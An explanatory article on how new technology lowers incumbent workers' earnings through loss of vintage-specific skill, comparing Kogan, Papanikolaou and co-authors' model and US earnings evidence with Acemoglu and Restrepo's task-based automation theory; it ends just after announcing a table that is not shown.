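# Vintage-specific human capital and technological displacement: the account of Dimitris Papanikolaou and co-authors

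## Two explanations of how new technology lowers workers' pay

Human capital is the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive and for which she earns her pay. The part that is useful only with one generation, or vintage, of a technology is called vintage-specific. When a new generation arrives, a worker can lose some of her effective skill, a loss called skill displacement. The economists Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller use this idea to explain how a new technology can raise demand for an occupation while the people already in it earn less. A better-known theory attributes falling pay to machines that take over workers' tasks.

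Both processes occurred in the window glass industry, where skilled workers once blew the glass by hand. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) use a 1934 study by Jerome to describe the industry's mechanization in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, a working paper revised in August 2022. Two inventions, the cylinder machine and the Colburn sheet machine, mechanized the work. By 1905, many hand-blowing plants had closed and blowers' wages had fallen by 40 percent. By 1925, the whole industry was mechanized, and two skilled trades and one semiskilled trade had all but disappeared. The new plants still needed skilled workers, but as machine operators.

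A blower could therefore lose in two ways. The machine did his task, so the industry needed less labor for it, and the skilled work that remained required knowledge he did not have. If the glassmakers had hired one well-paid operator for every blower they dismissed, demand for labor in the industry would have held steady, but the blowers would still have been poorer. We can't tell from the 40 percent fall in wages how much each cause contributed, because both lower a blower's wage. The four economists changed their emphasis between versions of their paper. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, December 2021 version) described the cylinder machine simply as a move from skilled hand labor to capital-intensive production. The August 2022 revision added the skilled machine operators.

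Other examples in the revision are closer to simple replacement of workers. A warp-tying machine in the weaving industry did the work of about 15 hand operators and needed one person to tend it. A later patent describes loan processing as labor-intensive and offers a cheaper way to screen applicants, which loan clerks had done by telephone and letter. These labor-saving technologies substitute for labor in a task, whereas labor-augmenting technologies complement it by making workers who can use them more productive. Kogan and colleagues add that skilled workers can lose their advantage without a new skill replacing theirs, when a new process standardizes their craft so that less skilled people can do it, as early factories did with artisans' work.

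### Automation in the task-based model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) developed the leading theory of replacement in *The Race between Man and Machine*. In their task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each performed by either labor or capital. They rank the tasks by labor's advantage over capital. Below a threshold, firms have the technology to use machines, and they do so wherever a machine costs less than a worker. Only people can do the tasks above the threshold. Automation raises the threshold, and innovators can also add new tasks at the top of the ranking, where labor's advantage is greatest.

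Raising the threshold affects wages through two channels. Workers lose the newly automated tasks and crowd into the remaining ones, where the added labor lowers the value of each further hour of work. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labor for the tasks people still do. The net effect on wages depends largely on how much the machine reduces costs. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces her as completely as a far better machine would, but it adds almost nothing to output, so little new demand for labor offsets the lost task.

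New tasks have the opposite effect. In the model, automation lowers the cost of producing with labor, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable. If capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, firms eventually automate everything. Otherwise the economy can settle on a stable path where automation and new tasks advance together. When Acemoglu and Restrepo let workers differ in skill, inequality rises during the transition that follows either faster automation or a burst of new tasks.

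Four years later the same two economists used the framework to explain pay differences between groups of workers, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). Its central relationship is short. In a simple version, where the size of a group stays fixed and its members cannot move into other groups' tasks,

percentage change in the group's wage ≈ (1/λ) × (percentage growth of output − percentage of the group's tasks lost to automation).

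The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how readily one task replaces another when their relative price changes. Suppose a group loses 5 percent of its tasks while output grows by 1 percent. Its wage falls by about 4 percent if λ is 1, and by about 8 percent if λ is 0.5, because buyers are then less willing to buy more of the tasks that displaced workers crowd into. A group that loses no tasks gains from the same technology. In the full model, displaced workers also compete for tasks that other groups perform, which spreads part of the loss to those groups.

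Acemoglu and Restrepo then sorted the US workforce into groups by education, age, sex and other characteristics, and estimated how many tasks each group had lost. The relative wage declines of groups that specialized in routine tasks in quickly automating industries account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades. The relationship between task losses and relative wages held when they controlled for the decline of unions and changes in firms' market power.

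However, the estimate concerns differences between groups, and much of the growth in inequality took place within them. In their survey *The Effects of Technical Change on Labor Market Inequalities*, Hornstein, Krusell and Violante (2004) report that sex, race, education and experience explain about 40 percent of the increase in the variance of log wages between 1963 and 1995. The other 60 percent arose among workers who were alike in all four respects. The survey and the 2022 paper measure different things over different years, so their percentages do not conflict. But a model in which every member of a group has the same skill and earns the same wage cannot explain why one member falls behind another.

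The economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode, whom Kogan and colleagues quote, raised a similar complaint in 2019. They wrote that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the people who work before and after automation "could be the same people", but in nineteenth-century manufacturing they were different people. An artisan carried out most or all of the steps of production and also ran the business, while the factory that displaced the artisan's shop divided this work among many workers.

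Some recent work on inequality does let the skills that a technology requires change over time. In *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025), Restrepo and his co-authors find that a technology's skill demands reverse as it ages. College graduates have an advantage in using new technologies, but the advantage wears off. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. Given that history, their model produces a rise of 25 log points (about 28 percent) in the pay of college graduates relative to other workers between 1980 and 2010, and a flattening afterwards, as in the data. The model still gives the advantage to graduates as a group. To reproduce the glass blowers' second misfortune, it would need to distinguish a graduate who has spent twenty years on the old system from one who has just left university.

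### Skills that belong to one technology

Economists had studied that difference well before the task-based model. They began by asking why people go on learning and using old methods when better ones are available. Chari and Hopenhayn (1991), in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*, explained this with a model economy in which each technology requires its own skills. A worker lives for two periods. She joins some vintage of technology as a beginner in the first period, and in the second she is an expert only in that vintage.

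Old vintages stay in use because beginners and experts make each other more productive. An established technology has plenty of experts, so a beginner's labor is valuable there from the start. The newest technology has few or none, and a beginner who chooses it earns less at first but more later, when her expertise is scarce and up to date. Because young workers are free to choose, pay adjusts until the choices are equally attractive over a lifetime, and it makes sense for some of them to train in a technology that is already out of date. The number of skilled workers is therefore small in the newest vintage, rises to a single peak in somewhat older ones and then declines, which means a technology reaches its widest use some time after it first appears. When technical progress speeds up, workers shift toward newer vintages and new methods spread faster.

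Chari and Hopenhayn (1986) proved in the first version of their paper, *Vintage Human Capital and the Diffusion of New Technology*, that the equilibrium in this economy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But progress in this economy is steady and everyone foresees it, so a beginner knows when she picks a trade how quickly it will become outdated, and her pay reflects this. A glass blower who had trained for a lifetime of hand blowing had neither that knowledge nor pay that reflected it. A new technology causes an unexpected loss only if it arrives in a burst that workers could not have taken into account when they chose their trade.

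Experts can also delay the adoption of a new technology. In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) modeled a single person who learns a technology by using it. She does not know the best settings at first, but she learns more about them with each use, so her mistakes shrink and her output rises toward a ceiling. Only a better technology can raise that ceiling, but only part of her knowledge carries over when she switches, and she loses more expertise the bigger the technological leap.

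In an invented example, the old technology yields 100 units without mistakes and the new one yields 130. An expert loses 10 percent of output to mistakes on the old technology and would lose 40 percent on the new one. She stays with the old one because it gives her 90 units and the new one would give her 78. A novice loses 70 percent on either, which leaves him 30 units on the old technology and 39 on the new, so he switches. Once he has learned the new technology as well as the expert knows hers, he produces 117 units to her 90. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking. In their model, someone can be so good at one technology that she never switches again and her output stops growing, while a less skilled person keeps moving to better technologies. People who compare only today's output are the most likely to get stuck, because those who count future gains will accept a larger temporary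 drop.

This explains workers' reluctance to switch better than it explains their falling pay. The expert in the example still makes her 90 units, and because the model has only one person, no rival brings down the price of what she makes. The blowers had rivals, and once machine-made glass was on the market, a blower could not keep his old wage by keeping his old method, because the plants that used it were closing.

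*Technological Acceleration, Skill Transferability, and the Rise in Residual Inequality* (Violante 2002) explicitly links lost skill to lost wages. Residual inequality, the 60 percent in the survey's figures, is the inequality among workers with similar recorded characteristics. Violante's workers operate machines of different ages, and a worker who changes machines can transfer only some of her skill, and less of it the more the two machines' technology differs. From the early 1970s, the quality of new equipment improved faster, which widened the gap between new machines and the older ones still in use. In the model, this made pay more unequal among identical workers, because finding a job takes time and some had found jobs with better machines than others. Workers who changed machines also lost more of their skill, which made skill levels more unequal.

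These losses are partly temporary, since a worker can learn the new machine. Hornstein and colleagues attribute about half of the rise in residual inequality to permanent differences between people, such as a higher return to ability, and the rest to temporary fluctuations in earnings. A theory in which technology raises the reward for inborn ability can explain only the permanent half. Violante calibrated his model, choosing its parameters to match known features of the economy, and found that it could account for 30 percent of the rise in US residual inequality, or most of the temporary part. The model also implies faster wage growth within a job and larger wage losses for workers who lose one, and he found support for both in the data. The 30 percent measures what the mechanism could produce in a calibrated economy and does not come from observing individual workers' skills going out of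 date.

Kogan and colleagues base a claim about individual workers on all three theories. If skill is partly specific to a technology, the workers most skilled in the existing one have the most to lose when it is replaced. They distinguish incumbents, who already work in an occupation and industry when a technology arrives, from new entrants, who join afterwards and have no old expertise to lose. Skill in a given technology can't be observed directly, so they use relative pay, a worker's earnings compared with those of others in the same occupation and industry, as a proxy. The claim therefore applies most strongly to the best-paid incumbents. The proxy is imperfect because high relative pay may contain a rent, which is pay above what the worker could earn in her next best job for reasons other than skill.

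To identify when a technology reaches a group of workers, Papanikolaou and his co-authors measure technology exposure, which is how closely an industry's new breakthrough patents match an occupation's tasks in a given year. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthrough patents suit the argument because, under Violante's mechanism, workers should lose the most skill when a technology departs sharply from what came before. But focusing on these patents makes the results less informative about the small, continual improvements that make up much technical change.

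### The authors and the versions of the paper

Kogan and Schmidt work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Papanikolaou and Seegmiller at Northwestern University. They first circulated the work as "Technological Change and Occupations over the Long Run". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published it as a working paper in December 2021, and the August 2022 revision put vintage-specific human capital in the title. In November 2023, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues released a new working paper, *Technology and Labor Displacement*, which replaced the single measure of exposure with separate measures for labor-saving and labor-augmenting technologies. An earlier abstract of that paper still included a model with vintage-specific human capital and a forecast of AI's effect on earnings. The abstract of the November 2025 revision mentions neither, and the title no longer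 refers to vintages. Kogan and colleagues still attribute the losses of older and higher-paid incumbents to vintage-specific human capital, although the model that now opens the paper builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework.

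## The model and where its predictions differ from task-based automation

The model that opens the November 2025 paper covers two periods. Better technology arrives in the second, and Kogan and colleagues represent it as a fall in the quality-adjusted price of capital. Capital includes software and production methods as well as machines, and each kind is useful for only one task. An industry makes its output from many tasks, and each occupation performs a few of them. Incumbent workers can't move to another occupation or industry, so they can't avoid a change in the pay for their tasks.

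Every task in Kogan and colleagues' model uses both labor and capital, and cheaper capital changes the mix, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model machines take over whole tasks. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a patented system for estimating construction costs, which is closely related to the non-routine work of architects. An architect who uses it still estimates costs, but with more capital.

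### How cheaper capital changes the wage for a task

Cheaper capital has two opposing effects on the wage for a task. Employers use more capital and less labor for each unit of the task, and the size of this shift depends on ν (nu), the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The task also becomes cheaper, so industries use more of it. The size of this increase depends on ψ (psi), the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which corresponds to λ in Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage equation. The wage rises if ψ is larger than ν and falls if ψ is smaller.

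Routine and non-routine tasks differ mainly in ν. A machine can follow the instructions for a routine task, so capital easily replaces labor and ν is high. In non-routine tasks, workers use capital as a tool and ν is low. An innovation is therefore labor-saving if it improves the capital for an occupation's routine tasks, and labor-augmenting if it improves the capital for its non-routine ones. The same invention can be labor-saving for one occupation and labor-augmenting for another. For example, a patented process for amplifying nucleic acids matches the routine tasks of medical laboratory technicians and the non-routine tasks of biochemists.

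A worker's exposure depends on how much the capital for her tasks improves and on how much of her pay comes from those tasks. For each unit of exposure, the wage effect (as a change in logarithms, which is close to a percentage when small) is

wage effect = (ψ − ν) × κ ÷ [(ψ + ζ) + (ν + ζ) × κ].

Here κ (kappa) is the amount employers spend on capital in the task for each dollar they spend on labor. The higher κ is, the more the price of capital matters. The elasticity of labor supply, ζ (zeta), measures how much more labor people supply to the task when its wage rises. When ζ is high, employment adjusts more and pay adjusts less.

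In this part of the model, pay and employment always move in the same direction, because a higher wage attracts labor and a lower one drives it away. In the US data, however, labor-augmenting technology raises employment in the exposed occupations while their incumbents earn less. Setting ν above ψ for non-routine tasks would explain the lower earnings, but it would also imply lower employment. Kogan and colleagues resolve this conflict by separating the wage per unit of skill from the amount of skill an incumbent has to sell.

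### Adding the loss of skill

When the capital for a non-routine task improves, an incumbent loses a fixed proportion of her skill in that task, β (beta) for each unit of improvement. She also faces a risk, ω (omega) for each unit, of having to start afresh with a skill level drawn at random from the range that existed in her occupation before the change. Larger improvements reduce skill more through both channels, as in Violante's model.

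The random draw favors nobody, but it costs the most skilled workers the most. Someone at the top of her occupation will almost certainly draw a lower level than she had, while someone near the bottom will probably draw a higher one. The draws change who is at the top without changing how unequal skill is among incumbents. The effect of labor-augmenting technology on an incumbent's earnings is then

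change in earnings ≈ exposure × [wage effect − β − ω × (her log skill − average log skill)].

Labor-saving technology has no such effect on skill. It lowers the wage for routine tasks, so workers in an occupation who earn the same share of their pay from those tasks see the same percentage fall in pay. The model therefore predicts that losses from labor-saving technology will be similar at all levels of relative pay, while losses from labor-augmenting technology will grow with relative pay. A theory in which technology only changes the demand for tasks would not predict this difference.

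### A worked example

Kogan and colleagues chose 11 parameters to fit the model as closely as possible to 17 figures, most of them their own estimates from US data. For non-routine tasks, ψ is 1.212, ν is 0.863, κ is 0.233 and ζ is 0.951. The numerator of the wage formula is 0.349 × 0.233, or 0.081, and the denominator is 2.586. The wage effect is therefore about +0.031 per unit of exposure. For routine tasks, where ν is 1.699, the effect is about −0.032.

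The skill loss β of 0.040 exceeds the wage effect of 0.031, so the average incumbent loses about 0.009 per unit even though each unit of her skill has become more valuable.

To scale these numbers realistically, the four economists compare a worker whose exposure is at the median with one at the 90th percentile, a difference of about 1.43 units. If architects' exposure to labor-augmenting technology rises by that much, a new entrant earns 4.5 percent more. An incumbent gains the same 4.5 percent from the higher wage but loses 5.8 percent through lower skill, which leaves her 1.3 percent worse off (1.2 percent using the rounded value of β). Employment in the occupation grows by about 4.2 percent over five years. The model can therefore produce lower earnings for incumbents alongside higher employment, which the wage formula alone could not.

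The best-paid architects face a further risk. Measured by relative pay, the top 5 percent have about three times the typical worker's skill. If such an architect works only on non-routine tasks, she has about a 1.6 percent chance of having to draw a new skill level, and a typical draw would leave her with a third of her old skill. This risk lowers her expected earnings by another 1.7 percent, for a total loss of 3.0 percent. Workers in the bottom quarter have about half the typical skill and would usually gain from a new draw, so their expected loss falls to 0.25 percent.

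The model's results and the estimates it should match are as follows, as percentage changes in earnings.

| Group | Model | Estimate from US data |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants | +4.50 | +4.10 |
| All incumbents | −1.30 | −1.31 |
| Incumbents, bottom quarter by relative pay | −0.25 | −0.89 |
| 25th to 50th percentile | −1.03 | −0.89 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | −1.57 | −1.09 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | −2.19 | −1.99 |
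| Top 5 percent | −3.01 | −4.64 |

The close match for entrants and for incumbents as a whole is weak support for the theory, because β can be set to whatever value closes the gap between them. The pattern across pay groups is a harder test, because a single parameter, ω, has to account for all of it. The model fits worst for the top pay group, where the theory matters most. It accounts for about two thirds of that group's loss, even though Kogan and colleagues tripled the weight on that figure when they fitted the model and cut the weight on the bottom group to a third.

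In the model, losses grow steadily with the logarithm of skill, but in the data they barely differ across the lower three quarters of workers and then grow sharply. If ω were large enough to match the estimated loss for the top 5 percent, with everything else unchanged, the model would predict a gain of about 0.8 percent for the bottom quarter, whereas the estimate for them is a small loss. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, because the estimate for the top 5 percent is imprecise and the model's predicted loss of 3.0 percent lies just inside its 95 percent confidence interval. The model may also leave out something that happens to the best-paid workers, such as the loss of a rent.

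Kogan and colleagues describe the model as producing winners and losers among incumbents in the same occupation. At the parameter values they chose, only about the least skilled 6 percent can expect to gain from the direct effect of labor-augmenting technology, although others will gain if they draw a high skill level.

Kogan and colleagues also assume that one unit of exposure, measured from the text of patents, equals one unit in the model, where it stands for a fall in the price of capital. Under this assumption, an increase of 1.43 units means that the capital for a worker with only non-routine tasks becomes about three quarters cheaper. Few tools become that much cheaper at once, so the parameters are more useful for checking whether the various estimates are compatible than for measuring how much skill a given fall in prices destroys.

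These figures also leave out a benefit shared by everyone in the industry. Cheaper capital lowers the price of the industry's product, and buyers switch between industries more readily (an elasticity of 1.7) than industries switch between tasks (1.2), so sales grow enough to raise the industry's demand for labor. In the calibrated model, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's overall exposure adds 2.7 percent to its workers' earnings, so an architect who loses 1.3 percent through the direct effect could still end up better off.

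### What the model leaves out

Workers in the model differ in skill but have no age, so two equally skilled architects, one aged 30 and the other 55, face the same expected loss. In the US data, older incumbents lose more from labor-augmenting technology. The model can explain this only if they had more of the old skill to begin with. It leaves out the possibility that they learn the new technology more slowly or have too few working years left to make learning it worthwhile.

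The model also assumes that the skill entrants bring exactly offsets the skill incumbents lose, so an occupation never runs short of skill, however fast technology changes. This keeps the wage formula simple, because the loss of incumbents' skill does not raise the wage for the skill that remains. It also rules out the possibility that innovation holds back output while too few people know how to use the new tools. The entrants' gain of 4.5 percent reflects only the higher wage for the task, so any extra pay for being more skilled than earlier workers would come on top of it.

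The August 2022 model did allow skill to become scarce. Kogan and colleagues assumed that technology complements skilled labor and replaces unskilled labor. Workers build up skill by doing their jobs and lose some of it in jumps when technology improves. New technology arrives about twice a year, and each time a skilled worker has a 23 percent chance of losing 6 percent of her skill. The average loss is nearly 3 percent a year, compared with gains from learning of 5.8 percent. Unskilled workers lose as well, because technology does their work and displaced skilled workers compete with them for what remains. Kogan and colleagues ran two experiments in which innovation permanently speeds up. If people learn no faster than before, skilled labor becomes scarcer and its pay advantage grows. The top 5 percent's share of income rises at first but ends below its starting point, because few workers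 keep a high level of skill for long. If people also learn faster, by just enough to keep the total amount of skilled labor constant, the pay advantage grows much less, but income inequality ends up higher. The gap between skilled and unskilled wages can therefore be a poor guide to inequality, which also depends on how many people build up skill and keep it.

### Comparison with Acemoglu and Restrepo's models

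The November 2025 model extends the task framework. If β and ω are both zero, no one loses skill, and workers who perform the same tasks see the same percentage change in pay. For routine tasks, the model's predictions are much the same as those of Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, since better machines reduce the pay of everyone who does those tasks. Evidence that automation lowers pay therefore fits both accounts. Their predictions differ for technologies that increase the demand for an occupation's labor.

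In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, automation lowers employment and may lower wages, while new tasks do the opposite. Neither change alone would make an occupation grow while its members' pay falls. Their 2022 model does not distinguish between newcomers and veterans in the same group.

The US pattern could also arise if a technology automated an occupation's old tasks and created new ones in it, so that employment grew while the incumbents' work disappeared. But the incumbents would share in the gains unless something kept them from taking up the new tasks. If the obstacle is that they were trained for the old tasks, this explanation also relies on vintage-specific human capital. New tasks and skill loss can therefore be part of the same account, although Kogan and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed.

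| Question | Kogan and colleagues, November 2025 | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a worker's skill? | Labor-augmenting technology destroys part of it | It stays the same, but automation reduces the tasks she can use it for |
| Who loses within an occupation? | Labor-saving technology hurts everyone about equally; labor-augmenting technology hurts the most skilled incumbents most | Workers in the same group lose equally |
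| Can pay fall while employment rises? | Yes, for incumbents | Not through automation or new tasks alone |
| How do entrants and incumbents compare? | Entrants gain from labor-augmenting technology, while the average incumbent loses | They fare the same if they belong to the same group |
| What do new tasks do? | The model has none | They raise the demand for labor and counteract automation |

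## What US earnings records show

Kogan and colleagues matched patents to the Social Security earnings of individual workers between 1981 and 2016 and followed the same people before and after a technology arrived. They tracked individuals because average pay in an occupation can hold steady while experienced workers' pay falls and newcomers' pay rises. The average can also rise if a technology drives out the lowest-paid workers.

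### How they measured exposure

Papanikolaou and his co-authors took task descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalog of jobs, and used the language model GPT-4 to label each task as routine or non-routine. It labeled about 62 percent as routine. They then compared the text of each breakthrough patent, meaning one in the most important tenth of patents, with an occupation's routine tasks and, separately, with its non-routine tasks. For this they used word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers so that two texts can match in meaning without sharing vocabulary. They counted only the closest fifth of matches.

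A worker's exposure to labor-augmenting technology in a given year is

exposure = non-routine share of her occupation's tasks × log(1 + total similarity between those tasks and her industry's new breakthrough patents).

Labor-saving exposure is calculated with the same formula, using routine tasks instead of non-routine ones. In an invented example, 60 percent of a biochemist's tasks are non-routine and the similarity scores of her industry's new patents add up to 4. Her labor-augmenting exposure is 0.6 × log 5, or 0.97. It would be 1.38 if the scores added up to 9, and zero in a year without breakthrough patents. The patent for amplifying DNA raises labor-augmenting exposure for biochemists but labor-saving exposure for laboratory technicians.

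The formula assigns a patent to the industry of the firm that owns it. A technician at the biotechnology company that patented the process therefore counts as exposed, while one at a hospital that later bought the equipment does not. Kogan and colleagues also have no record of when employers adopted a technology, so they use the year the patent was issued.

The earnings sample covers workers aged 25 to 55 whose occupation was recorded in a Census survey no more than three years earlier. The median worker earned about $50,000 a year in 2015 dollars. For each worker, Kogan and colleagues compare average earnings over the next five years with the average over the previous three, after adjusting for the usual effect of age. They count earnings from any employer, so a worker stays in the data even if she changes her job, industry or occupation. The main regressions use about 1.2 million observations,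 each covering one worker in one year.

The regressions control for anything that affects a whole industry or occupation in a given year. The estimates come from comparing, for example, biochemists in an industry with many relevant patents to biochemists in other industries, and to people of similar age and past earnings who do other jobs in the same industry.

Inventors may respond to the job market, which would distort these comparisons. Firms that can't find enough technicians, for example, have a reason to invent machines to replace them. Kogan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an instrument, a prediction of exposure that leaves out current conditions in the job. They predicted the number of breakthroughs in each field of technology from breakthroughs in other fields 5 to 20 years earlier, and linked fields to jobs by the content of older patents. The method works if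 those earlier breakthroughs affected workers' pay only through the technologies they led to. They also checked whether workers' past earnings growth predicted their later exposure, and found that it did not.

### Who gained and who lost

The table gives the main estimates without the instrument, as percentage changes when exposure rises from the median to the 90th percentile. The first three rows cover ten years and the rest cover five. An asterisk marks an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

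| Outcome | Labor-augmenting | Labor-saving |
|---|---|---|
| Total wage bill of the occupation in the industry | +9.10 | −4.60 |
| Employment | +8.29 | −3.87 |
| Average earnings | +0.81* | −0.73 |
| Earnings of incumbents | −1.31 | −2.06 |
| Earnings of new entrants | +4.10 | +0.34* |
| Incumbents aged 25 to 35 | −0.04* | −2.15 |
| Incumbents aged 35 to 45 | −1.65 | −1.54 |
| Incumbents aged 45 to 55 | −1.75 | −2.77 |
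| Incumbents in the bottom quarter by relative pay | −0.89* | −2.14 |
| Incumbents in the top 5 percent by relative pay | −4.64 | −2.58 |
| Incumbents without a college degree | −1.03 | −2.04 |
| Incumbents with a college degree | −1.63 | −2.38 |

The employment figures support Kogan and colleagues' labels for the two kinds of technology. Labor-augmenting technology adds jobs, and nearly all of the 9.1 percent increase in the wage bill comes from the added jobs. Average earnings hardly change, even though incumbents lose and entrants gain.

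The best-paid incumbents lose the most from labor-augmenting technology. A worker in the top 5 percent of her occupation and industry who earns $150,000 would lose about $7,000 a year. Losses from labor-saving technology average 2.1 percent, or about $1,000 a year for the median worker. They are nearly as large for the bottom quarter as for the top 5 percent, and they differ little by education.

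If relative pay is used to measure experience, the most experienced workers therefore lose the most only from labor-augmenting technology. Age is a less useful measure, because workers aged 45 to 55 lose more than those aged 25 to 35 from both kinds of technology. The gaps are similar when estimated with the instrument, at 1.4 percentage points for labor-augmenting technology and 1.1 for labor-saving. The two kinds differ more clearly in their effect on younger workers, who lose about 2 percent from labor-saving technology and almost nothing from labor-augmenting technology. Older workers may also find it harder to recover from any setback, so most of the support for vintage-specific skill comes from the results by relative pay.

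Labor-saving technology has hurt office workers as well as factory workers. In the 1990s, many new patents for electronic commerce matched the routine tasks of order clerks, whose hourly wages then fell by about 20 percent relative to those of other clerks. Labor-augmenting technology reduced incumbents' earnings mainly in services and in occupations that rely on cognitive skills. Neither kind of technology had much effect on earnings in occupations that mainly involve dealing with people.

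The controls remove any gain from innovation that a whole industry shares, so these figures all leave it out. To estimate that gain, Kogan and colleagues compared narrow industries within the same broad sector. When an industry's overall exposure rose by one standard deviation, its productivity rose by 6.0 percent over five years and its workers' earnings by 2.5 percent, apart from the direct effects. The direct effects in the same regression were −2.8 percent for labor-saving technology and −2.0 percent for labor-augmenting technology, so a typical incumbent with one of these effects and the industry's gain would roughly break even. The estimate of the gain is less secure than the others, since something else, such as growing demand for its product, may lead a narrow industry both to innovate and to raise pay.

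### Weak points in the estimates

With the instrument, the average incumbent's loss from labor-augmenting technology is 1.2 percent, almost the same as before, but the margin of error includes zero. The loss for the best-paid 5 percent is again 4.6 percent and is still clearly different from zero. It also holds up when the exposure measure changes, at 5.3 percent if GPT-4 sorts tasks by the experience they require and 4.3 percent if patents also count in the industries that buy from the patent's owner. With the latter measure, the average loss is again indistinguishable from zero. We can therefore be more confident that labor-augmenting technology hurts the best-paid incumbents than that it hurts incumbents in general.

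The entrants' gain is estimated from about 57,500 observations. Kogan and colleagues count someone as an entrant if she moves in from another industry and stays for at least two years, and they compare her later earnings with what similar incumbents earned before the technology arrived. People who expect to do well are more likely to move, and those who do badly may leave within two years. Both would make the gain look larger than it is. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge this selection problem and put more weight on the differences among incumbents. The data also don't show whether entrants know the new technology better than incumbents do.

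The results on unemployment only partly fit the theory. Kogan and colleagues count a worker as long-term unemployed if she has no earnings from an employer for three years in a row. About 3.3 percent of the sample meet this definition within five years. Labor-augmenting technology raises the share by 0.8 percentage points for the top 5 percent by relative pay and by 0.25 points for the bottom quarter, as the theory predicts. But it raises the share by about half a point for workers aged 25 to 35 and by only 0.24 points for those aged 45 to 55. If older workers lose the most skill, they should have more trouble finding work again. The measure is crude, however, because it also counts people who start a business or return to full-time study, which younger workers may do more often.

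### Lost skill or lost rent

High relative pay may reflect a rent instead of skill, and a new technology could remove the rent without making anyone's knowledge obsolete. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) added rents to their task-based model. The rents can come from bargaining, licensing rules or employers who pay extra to motivate staff.

Rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, make automation more likely. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine does an hour's work for $25. The employer saves $5 by automating, and the worker moves to a $20 job. The economy is worse off, because it spends $25 on the machine to gain $20 of output from the worker's new job. Automation therefore tends to remove the jobs with the highest rents, and the people who held them lose more than a fall in demand for their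 labor would explain.

In US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest wage losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within the demographic groups that automation affected. These workers had earned about 35 percent more in the jobs they lost than they could earn elsewhere. The loss of this premium, or rent, accounts for about a fifth of the affected groups' relative wage decline. The inefficient choice of tasks to automate canceled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gain.

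Acemoglu and Restrepo don't offer this as an explanation of the earnings records. They write that the work of Kogan and colleagues overlaps little with their own, and they define rents to exclude high pay for specialized skills. But both theories predict that well-paid people lose more than others who look similar in the data, so such losses alone can't show which theory is right.

The best-paid workers lose about as much from labor-saving technology as everyone else does. Their large losses come from technology that expands employment in their occupation. If automation removes rents, they should lose the most from labor-saving technology, so this result favors the lost-skill explanation. It doesn't contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings, because they compare people across all the jobs that a demographic group holds, whereas relative pay compares people within one occupation and industry.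 A rent that everyone in an occupation shares would affect their results but not relative pay.

In the August 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues addressed other explanations of high relative pay by reranking workers after subtracting the average wage at their firm, or after adjusting for location, age, sex and union membership. The best-paid still lost the most. In the November 2025 version, they repeated the exercise for labor-augmenting technology with six alternative rankings, and the loss for the top 5 percent stayed between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. These adjustments account for rents that a firm or union provides to all its workers, but not for a rent that one worker has secured for herself, such as a raise she won by threatening to leave.

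The 2022 version also showed that the best-paid workers' extra losses were larger in occupations that require more related experience, where skills are probably more specialized. This supports the skill account, but pay that rises with seniority could produce the same pattern. In some jobs the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle. For example, the only engineer who understands an old system can use that knowledge to bargain for higher pay. When the company replaces the system, she loses both the value of her knowledge and her bargaining power.

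Kogan and colleagues also reported in 2022 that separations from employers explained most of the earnings losses of low-paid workers but only a modest part of the losses of the best-paid. They took this as a sign that some of the top earners' skills had become obsolete and that automation was not the only cause. The finding also counted against rents as an explanation, since a worker who earns a rent in a particular job would usually lose it by losing the job.

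The November 2025 version gives a very different figure. Kogan and colleagues now define job loss as a change of employer within five years combined with earnings growth in the bottom fifth for that year. Labor-augmenting technology raises the probability of such a job loss by 3.8 percentage points for the top 5 percent. Earnings fall by an average of 94 log points, or about 61 percent, for people who lose a job in this way. Multiplying the increase in probability by this average fall gives 3.6 log points of the total loss of 4.6, close to the share of almost three quarters that Kogan and colleagues report.

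The two versions use different methods and different measures of exposure, so the new figure doesn't disprove the old one. The new definition also counts only job changes followed by very poor earnings, which makes a large share more likely. But the argument from job loss no longer helps rule out rents. If most of the top earners' losses come from losing a job, these workers could have lost a rent that the job paid, or their employers could have dismissed them because their skills were out of date. The better evidence against rents is the contrast between the two kinds of technology, together with the alternative rankings.

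### Losses when a rival firm innovates

Well-paid workers can also lose earnings because a competitor takes their employer's business. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, separated innovation by a worker's own firm from innovation by its competitors. Innovation by competitors was followed by lower earnings and a greater risk of very large losses. Innovation by the worker's own firm raised average earnings modestly but made them less predictable. In their model, such innovation increases the firm's profits and the chance that a skilled worker no longer suits the new technology. This mismatch is close to the idea of vintage-specific skill.

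The paper's page on SSRN, a working-paper repository, shows a March 2026 revision with the same abstract. By then, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025) had incorporated the work into a new paper, *Winners and Losers*, with new estimates. They valued patents by how much the owner's share price rose when the patent was granted, and followed 780,000 employees of publicly traded firms. The table shows the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in innovation over five years.

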